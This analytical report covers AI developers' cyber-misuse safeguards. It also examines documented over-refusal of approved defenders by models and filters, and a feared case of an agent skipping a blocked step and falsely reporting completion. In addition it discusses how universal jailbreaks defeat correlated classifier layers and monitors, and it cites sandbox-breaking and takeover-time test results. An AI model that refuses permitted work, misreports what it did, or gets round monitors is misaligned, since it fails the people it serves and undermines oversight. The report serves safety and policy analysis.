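Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so conversations that both missed don't count against either. The method also asks a model whether it has been tricked, and a model that has just fallen for a trick may not recognize it. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is better evidence of its value than the percentages.

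A company can only search past traffic if it has kept it. Many business customers don't want their prompts stored, because the prompts contain source code or confidential documents. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models at that level of ability, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It said this would help it catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

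OpenAI instead designed Astra's monitoring of unauthorised actions to respect its existing agreements to store nothing for certain customers. As a result, it can't always explain in detail why it paused a conversation. Anthropic's rule gives investigators more evidence, but honest customers give up some privacy so that the company can look for a small number of dishonest ones. Thirty days may also be too short for a slow campaign unless something flags it in the meantime.

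### How the published stacks compare

The three stacks have a lot in common:

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes, with stronger training against jailbreaks |
| First screen | Activation probe on all traffic | Topic classifiers reading text and activations | Same design as Sol |
| Second check | Language-model classifier | Safety reasoner | Safety reasoner |
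| After a block | Opus 4.8 answers, or a refusal for direct connections | User may retry on a weaker model | Response blocked |
| Risky accounts | Later analysis of misuse patterns | Closer monitoring, restrictions and bans | The same, plus stricter refusals and wider monitoring context |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on the systems around the model. It estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Sol's own refusals remained fairly weak against jailbreaks, and it depended heavily on its classifiers. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself, which made its refusals much harder to get past in the company's jailbreak tests. Astra should therefore depend less on its classifiers than Sol did.

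Anthropic's November update seems to have reduced how often the safeguards interrupt people. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both can be true if the classifiers have become more accurate, but a looser policy could also reduce blocked requests without any gain in accuracy.

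### Whether the layers fail together

OpenAI said it layered GPT-5.6's safeguards because no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse. The blogger thezvi quotes that statement in *GPT-5.6* and guesses that the layered strategy is robust for now. People usually argue for layering by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same attacks fool every layer, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

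Some of OpenAI's figures suggest that its safeguards often miss the same cases. The company tested GPT-5.6's monitor on a deliberately difficult set of cyber conversations. The check on prompts caught 74.9% of the harmful cases, the check on generated text caught 79.8%, and the whole system caught 80.6%, so the prompt check added less than one percentage point to what the other check caught alone. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), and the system would have caught about 95%. This calculation assumes that all three figures cover the same cases and that either check is enough to count as a catch, but OpenAI doesn't state either. In biology, the prompt check added about five points, so the overlap there was smaller.

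The overlap in failures is unsurprising because both checks belong to one monitor and apply the same written policy, so a gap in the policy affects both. Layers may also share training data, in which case a kind of jailbreak missing from that data could get past all of them. A probe has the added weakness of relying on the internal activity of the same model that the jailbreak is meant to mislead.

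Developers can try to make their safeguards less likely to fail on the same attacks. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its biology classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but it doesn't say it does this for cyber. Using different information in each layer would also help. Monitoring an account's behaviour over a month can reveal things that today's message doesn't contain, so it should fail for different reasons than a classifier that reads only that message. I expect a second text classifier to add less, even if it is very good.

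There is also evidence that classifiers can stop attacks that get past a model's own refusals. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak its automated attackers had found for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark based on known software flaws. With classifier blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so its refusals provided almost no protection. With blocking turned on, the success rate fell to 10.0%, and after further fixes it fell to zero.

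But that result concerns one attack, which OpenAI had already studied and fixed. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of the same model, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time, which ordinary attackers can't, so a criminal would presumably need longer. Even so, their success is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added layer multiplies the difficulty. Skilled attackers look for one approach that works on all three filters at once, instead of trying prompts at random.

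Serious cyber work takes an agent dozens or hundreds of turns, and OpenAI also argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. If a task has 50 steps and each has a 90% chance of getting through, the chance that all 50 do is about 0.5%. Like the argument about layers, this assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because whatever works on the first step will probably work on the other 49. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

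How much safeguards limit misuse also depends on what happens after a block. If each step of a 50-step attack has a 10% chance of being blocked and the attacker can retry the failed step, the attack takes about 56 attempts on average, so the blocks do little to deter it. If a block gets the account banned, the attacker has to start again. Bans also limit the search for a jailbreak. If safeguards let through one attempt in a thousand, an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Losing the account after twenty attempts reduces that chance to 2%, unless the attacker can easily open another.

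## Wrongly blocked requests and what they cost defenders

Banning an account after twenty flagged requests slows an attacker's search for a jailbreak, but it would also lock out a malware analyst whose ordinary work triggered the classifier twenty times. A developer therefore has to treat flagged requests more leniently when more of them come from honest people.

### Choosing a cut-off

A classifier usually scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so their scores overlap and no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Only a better classifier can improve both at once, so a fair comparison of two classifiers holds their false-positive rates (the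 share of legitimate requests they block) equal.

Anthropic creates its safety margin by deliberately setting the cut-off low, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also makes weak jailbreaks less effective. A trick that makes a request look only slightly safer than it is moves it into the band of probably harmless requests, which are still blocked.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It said it accepted the extra false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic had not yet seen how its new classifiers would hold up in public use, so it was sensible to start strict and loosen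 later. The launch announcement, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, said the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that the company aimed to reduce false positives over time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are offensive. The classifier catches 950 of the offensive sessions. It also flags 4% of the other 999,000, or 39,960 sessions. About 2.3% of the 40,910 flagged sessions are therefore offensive.

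If the developer raises the cut-off so that the classifier flags only 1% of the honest sessions but catches 800 attackers instead of 950, honest users get 29,970 fewer blocks and 150 more attackers get through. The lower cut-off therefore disrupts about 200 honest sessions for each extra attacker it stops. That is well worth it to stop someone who would otherwise have built a zero-day exploit against a hospital, but clearly not to stop a network scan that free tools do just as well.

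Reducing the false-positive rate would help far more than catching the last 50 attackers. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the first example would produce about 500 false flags, and nearly two-thirds of all flags would be correct. But Anthropic developed its method mainly on chemical weapons, where few legitimate users make requests that resemble an attacker's. A cyber classifier with the same catch rate will probably block more legitimate work.

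### What the published figures leave out

The best-known figure for Fable 5 is Anthropic's statement that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats it in its summary for corporate buyers. The figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, including blocks unrelated to cybersecurity. The hypothetical classifier above flagged 4.1% of sessions, so its developer could also advertise a rate under 5%, even though almost 98% of its flags were wrong.

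The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the cloud storage company, objects that security teams are "not a representative sample of sessions". Suppose that security work makes up 5% of the honest sessions in the invented example and receives three-quarters of the mistaken flags. The classifier then interrupts 60% of security sessions and about 1% of everyone else's, while the overall false-positive rate is still 4%.

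A result that looks excellent for a safeguard can also be bad for defenders. Box reports that Fable 5 scored zero on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, where the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A model that scores zero doesn't help attackers, but it also doesn't help a security team reproduce a known flaw to check whether its own systems are exposed.

Anthropic's later changes give some idea of how wide its safety margin was at launch. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the work it had been blocking was apparently safe to allow. In cybersecurity, false positives rose after a classifier update in June, and the 55% reduction came only in November, with Fable 5.2. Neither percentage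 is a false-positive rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would need to measure what share of requests its classifiers block in a sample that security experts have judged legitimate.

### Complaints from security practitioners

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried Fable 5 on routine tasks when it came out. He told CSO Online that the system had automatically sent his incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks*, 2026). CSO Online suggested that, if wider testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be flagging cybersecurity as a topic instead of distinguishing benign from malicious activity.

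Lee's account describes one person's initial testing and includes no counts. It is still awkward for Anthropic, because its own policy classifies searching logs for signs of an intruder as benign. Anthropic maintained that it had chosen safety over convenience and would keep refining the system.

Lee at least knew that a weaker model had answered him. For requests about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic originally made Fable 5 less helpful without telling the user. After an outcry, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog, the company apologised and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. A hidden restriction would be particularly dangerous in security work, because an analyst who received a deliberately weakened review of a server's logs might conclude that nobody had broken in.

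The highest-stakes complaint came from Hugging Face, whose staff couldn't get commercial models to analyse the July attack on its systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The attack consisted of thousands of actions, and Siddik notes that Hugging Face reported reconstructing it within hours with a language model's help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that limits on cybersecurity work will drive American companies' customers to Chinese rivals.

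### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, treated every refusal in their data from the student defence competition as a mistake, because the organisers had approved all the work. Overall, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the 2,390 requests. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models refused most often on the tasks where a defender under attack would most want help. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making its settings more secure) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest, though some of that gap may be because requests with those words involved riskier tasks. A numerical representation of a request's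 whole meaning predicted refusals much better than its keywords and claims of authority did, which suggests that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

Requests that claimed authority by mentioning the competition, the defending team or permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those that didn't. Removing these statements but keeping the technical content lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to account for most of the difference.

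The reported rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and in a sample of 200 answers this method counted 50% as refusals, while human raters counted 35%. The models they tested are also two years old, and their developers have since added much stronger classifiers.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that covers current models. It has 430 tasks, built from known vulnerabilities and hacking-competition challenges, and turns each into three separate requests. In the first, the model has to find and explain a vulnerability in source code. In the second, it receives a description of the flaw and has to write a proof of concept. In the third, it has to write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as running commands on the machine.

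The researchers count every request for analysis as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated how close each one would bring an attacker to a working attack. A level 1 proof of concept only shows that the flaw can be reached, for example by crashing the program. Level 2 gives the attacker limited control, level 3 gives a strong and reusable means of attack, and level 4 is a finished attack or something very close to it. For the main results, the researchers count levels 1 and 2 as safe, which makes 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

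To check that the ratings were meaningful, the researchers gave two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asked them to write the exploits. Having the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks at level 4, but only from 14 to 17 of 24 at level 3.

If the companies' safeguards tracked this kind of danger, they would block many more of the high-risk proofs of concept than the low-risk ones. They mostly didn't:

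| Model | Low-risk proofs of concept refused | High-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

The five models in the first row also refused every request for an exploit. Their refusal rates on safe requests ranged from 28% to 62%. Opus 4.8 refused the low-risk demonstrations more often than the dangerous ones.

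Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on whose policy is used to judge them. OpenAI intends to refuse ordinary users' requests for proofs of concept, even harmless ones. Of the 162 safe requests that Astra refused, 157 were for proofs of concept, and only five were among the 430 requests for analysis. Astra therefore followed OpenAI's rule almost perfectly, and Saebo and colleagues are objecting to the rule itself. Their overall score adds the share of safe requests a model helps with to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracts one. A model that allowed all analysis and refused everything else would score 0.733, and Astra scored 0.724. To score much higher, a model would have to distinguish harmless proofs of concept from dangerous ones.

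Opus 5.5's refusals are harder to justify. It helped with 37.6% of the safe requests, all of them analysis, so it must have refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Some of those refusals may have been deliberate, since Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 also block some searches for flaws. The researchers also recorded a refusal and stopped the run whenever the system fell back to a weaker model, though a real user would often have received an answer from that model.

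Provider filters and fallbacks, rather than the models themselves, accounted for 99.5% of the refusals by the seven closed models, so companies could probably fix much of the over-blocking by improving their classifiers, without retraining the models. Astra's filter nearly always blocked at once, whereas Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) on average before its filter stopped it. A late block wastes a defender's time and may come too late to keep the result from an attacker. In 12 refused runs, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit.

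Explaining the purpose of the work didn't help honest users much here either. The researchers tested five models on a subset of the tasks, adding realistic introductions such as a lab assignment or a job on a security team. Three hardly changed. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra became less strict with risky ones.

Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, and their experts often disagreed. Two experts gave the same proof of concept the same level only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. The division between safe and risky is therefore somewhat uncertain, but no plausible change to it would explain why five models refused all 430 proofs of concept. The ratings also don't account for what attackers can already get elsewhere. Many of the tasks come from a public archive of exploits, so even some "risky" answers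 might give an attacker little uplift.

### Whether over-blocking reduces security

Campbell and colleagues argue that excessive refusals can leave the world less secure. A criminal can use a model without safeguards or jailbreak one that has them, while a company that follows the rules can't jailbreak a model and may be reluctant to use one without safeguards. *CyberDualEval* offers some support. Its three open-weight models almost never refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Someone whom Astra refuses can therefore turn to an open-weight model for capable help with exploiting known flaws.

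Wrongful refusals could do more harm when the defender is an automated agent. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent responding to a break-in might instead skip the blocked step and report that it had finished, leaving the system exposed. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, and because one blocked step can spoil a long task, even a small false-positive rate could cause serious damage.

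However, defenders can download open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did, so these models don't favour attackers unless defenders lack the hardware or aren't allowed to use them. Blocking denies both sides the restricted model's extra ability, and defenders lose most from this while that ability is still rare. According to SC Media, Anthropic predicted when it launched Fable 5 that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months. Each month that a security team can't use the restricted model leaves it less time to find its own flaws before attackers could get a comparable one.

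Developers can reply that a block rarely leaves defenders without help, because a weaker model takes over or vetted users can apply for fewer restrictions. Falling back to a weaker model works well for the kind of task Lee described, because reading logs doesn't require top exploit-writing ability.

Fallback works much less well for dual-use tasks, because the weaker model has safeguards of its own. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 can reproduce nearly 80% of the known vulnerabilities in one test without safeguards, but only 1% with them. If Fable 5 blocks a defender's dual-use request, Opus 4.8 will probably block it too. Fallback therefore makes up for most of the loss when a classifier misjudges plainly benign work, but very little of it when the company blocks dual-use work on purpose.

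For dual-use work, the reply depends on trusted access, which can remove most of the restriction, as it did in OpenAI's own tests of Astra. But trusted access helps only defenders who have it when they need it. A week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos to 150 organisations, and a small company that discovers an intruder is unlikely to be one of them.

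## Access programmes for vetted defenders

Refusals and classifiers limit what people can ask a model. An access programme lets the developer allow dual-use work for people it has vetted and keep blocking it for everyone else. The vetting uses evidence that a prompt doesn't contain, such as a passport or a company registration. A company that can't get help from a restricted model during an attack might have got it by applying for trusted access beforehand. But an attacker who gets hold of an approved account no longer needs a jailbreak for the work that account is approved for.

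### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the wording of a request rarely shows who is asking, OpenAI decided to rely on the user's identity. TestingCatalog reports that the company expanded the pilot in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security tasks.

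OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) uses a published flaw in a web framework to illustrate the levels of access. With default safeguards, GPT-5.5 would not write a proof-of-concept exploit. With trusted access, the same model wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, also prepared the live test.

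In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for exploit development and security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, including requests to develop exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with default safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

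Blue made so little difference because it removes the classifiers around Sol and leaves the model's own refusals in place. Those refusals stop a user who asks plainly, but they gave almost no protection against OpenAI's best jailbreak. A criminal with a Blue account might therefore get much more help from Sol than one would expect from the 2.0%, unless OpenAI's monitoring caught them.

Adults can apply for Blue on their own or through an employer. With a few exceptions, Red is open only to businesses and other organisations. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Users must accept legal terms and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Since September it has also required individual members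 to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then turns it on for a request. Some safeguards apply even with Red.

OpenAI has been more cautious with Astra. It first gave the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reports included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI said in September that access through Blue would follow, but by the end of November this had only partly happened. Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. Independent researchers can't normally apply for Red, so they get the same Astra as unvetted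 users.

GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training could help with authorisation, which an identity check doesn't settle.

### Anthropic's programme

In April 2026 Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of users, made up of eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme, which included up to $100 million in usage credits. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program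 to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. It is moving Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the terms:

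| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
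| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does offensive security work. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

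The tiers also have different security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication. Until stricter rules start on 15 December, it allows only API keys (the credentials programs use to connect) that expire within seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, although Anthropic's software enforces some of them. For instance, if a team on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its seat limit, the whole team loses access until it is back within the limit.

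Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default people review the automated flags. But organisations already exempt from data retention on Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for their internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence about some of its most trusted users. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent remain prohibited in every tier.

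Although the two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an identity check, it is slow for an emergency. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack on its systems within hours, so a company in that position would need approval before the attack.

### Giving defenders results without the model

A developer can also run the restricted model on defenders' behalf and give them only the results. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run the scans in Claude Security, its code-scanning product. A customer selects a body of code and receives a list of vulnerabilities, each with confidence and severity ratings and a suggested fix. The customer can't give Mythos other instructions. To apply a fix, they use whichever models they already have, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on similar terms.

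Anthropic's reason is that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Someone who can receive only a patch or an alert can't converse with the model, so they can't try one jailbreak after another or ask for the next step of an attack, such as turning a reported flaw into an exploit.

This seems right, though Anthropic doesn't measure how much the risk falls. The results are still dual-use, since a skilled attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a patch. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic checks ownership, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it does this. Customers also choose the code that Mythos reads, so they still have some influence over the model.

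Output-only access suits organisations that would struggle to use a powerful cyber model themselves. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), notes that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models, and proposes reaching them through security vendors and other intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that builds its cyber models into products and services defenders already use. But penetration testers need to direct the work step by step, so a fixed list of findings can't replace direct access for them.

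Anthropic applies the same logic to companies that want to serve customers. It accepts applications for services in which the applicant's own staff operate the model and deliver finished reports. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

### How to measure an access programme

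Refusal rates are a weak measure of an access programme's strength, because the programme exists to reduce refusals. The programme fails when someone misuses an approved account. A criminal might get approved under a false identity, steal an honest member's account or borrow one from a friend. An approved employee might also decide to attack someone. In each case, the damage depends on how long the developer takes to notice.

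A developer could measure how often applicants with false identities are admitted by hiring testers to apply under invented ones. If the developer rejected all of 100 such applications, the true admission rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, so a convincing test would need many applications. The false identities would also need to be realistic, since a state intelligence service can register a company and wait a year before applying.

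Theft and sharing are harder to count because the developer sees only the cases it detects. A low number of reported thefts could mean that accounts are secure or that monitoring is poor. A drill would be more informative. With a member's consent, a red team could take over their account and misuse it against a system built for the drill, without telling the developer's monitoring staff. A similar drill with a cooperating employee would test whether monitoring catches insiders. Insiders are probably the hardest to detect, since they already work from the right device and their normal work may look like an attack.

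The risk of a stolen account also grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 12% with 25 users and about 31% with 75. A programme with 10,000 users should expect 50 thefts a year. Seat limits therefore reduce risk even if vetting doesn't improve.

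The faster a model works, the faster detection needs to be. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to takeover was 15.4 hours, so a monitor that needed a full day to react would have been too late for more than half of its takeovers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures on its programme page for false identities admitted, accounts stolen or shared, misuse by insiders, time to detect abuse, or the share of honest applicants turned away. OpenAI's February, May and August announcements of its access tiers don't include these figures either. The companies have mostly published requirements, such as hardware keys and background checks. These are sensible, but they don't show how often a programme fails. OpenAI's 95.0% completion rate does indicate how much an impostor with Red access could get.

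### Broad access or a small group

OpenAI has made the main case for broad access. Its April plan, published a few weeks after Glasswing began, criticises limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. OpenAI argues that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, that mid-tier models already help them, and that comparable abilities will spread anyway. It concludes that developers should first equip as many trustworthy defenders as possible, with stricter vetting for more powerful models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the $1 billion the company committed in September to subsidised access, training and support.

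When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it justified limiting access to a small group by saying that it still needed better safeguards to block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs, and that its partners' systems made up a very large share of what attackers could target. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. When a browser maker fixes such a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen members can protect a great many people.

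Much of the disagreement is about where defence is weakest. If the main problem is undiscovered flaws in common software, a small group of software makers can do most of the defensive work. OpenAI's plan emphasises old systems and inconsistent patching. A browser maker can't fix those problems for a hospital, so the hospital's own staff or contractors need help too.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, because two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Those decisions can affect competition between security firms. Objective, published criteria make the decisions less arbitrary, since a rejected firm can find out what evidence it lacks, but an impostor can also use them to learn what to forge.

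Both companies rely partly on subjective judgement. OpenAI assesses how much an applicant could strengthen security, which is hard to reduce to a checklist. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic said it also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

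The two companies' access programmes have since become more similar, and in one respect the companies have swapped positions. A bug bounty hunter with a passport can now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2. The same person can apply to OpenAI for Blue, but Blue reduces refusals only on models less capable than Astra.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Even perfect vetting fails if the people it excludes can build the restricted tool themselves. The best direct test of this comes from biology, where some developers restrict specialised AI tools that could help design dangerous pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access and checks on users, and argues that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tools.

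AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains the concern that reverse-engineering could undermine safeguards on closed tools. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave four AI models the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either a paper's abstract or its full text, but no internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool on one function, as a percentage of the original tool's score. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

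The agents had to rebuild three tools. All four models matched the simplest, a closed-source program for designing molecules, with average scores between 99.2% and 101.6%. On ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101.0% with only the abstract. Each attempt cost an average of $12.73 for the molecule-design program and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN.

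No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known structures instead of a generator. Opus 5 scored at most 60%, and its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The original training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours, so the agents may have had too little computing power.

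An agent that scored above 100% had optimised hard for one measure and had not necessarily built a better tool. The models may also have remembered published code. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 at the closed-source tool. The closed-source result is therefore the most relevant to restricted access, but its test was easy because the agents mainly had to produce chemically valid molecules.

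Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't by itself guarantee control over a tool's abilities. Because they supplied the training data, their study can't show what an agent would achieve without it. They suggest further research on restricting access to data.

The study provides little evidence about how quickly a determined outsider could copy a restricted cyber model, because nobody can rebuild Mythos on one graphics processor for $20. Cyber access programmes face a greater threat from other developers who train comparable models and release them openly. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a defender who waits two months for approval loses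 29% to 50% of the head start the restriction was meant to provide.

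## How serious a jailbreak is, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

An attacker who can't get a vetted account can try to jailbreak the public model instead. Some jailbreaks give attackers almost nothing beyond what free tools offer, while others might give them most of what an approved penetration tester gets. Developers can't hope to prevent every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore not very informative without knowing how serious the jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about how serious a jailbreak was that Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

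### How far a bypass reaches

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds according to what they unblock. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets past the classifiers with a request that Anthropic was blocking only as a precaution. Fable 5's safety margin is unusually wide, so a great many requests fall into this group, including searches for flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic also counts a bypass as minor if it sometimes unblocks ambiguous requests but doesn't unblock the core harmful behaviours, such as building a chain of exploits.

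A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one specific core behaviour. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who can get help with only one step still has to complete the others without it. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, so one technique may be enough for the whole attack.

This classification combines how dangerous the unblocked behaviour is with how many requests the technique works for, and the two needn't rise together. For example, a technique that worked on every request in the safety margin but nothing beyond it would be very broad and nearly harmless. A criminal group might pay a great deal for a much narrower technique that only got the model to find zero-day vulnerabilities in a popular browser.

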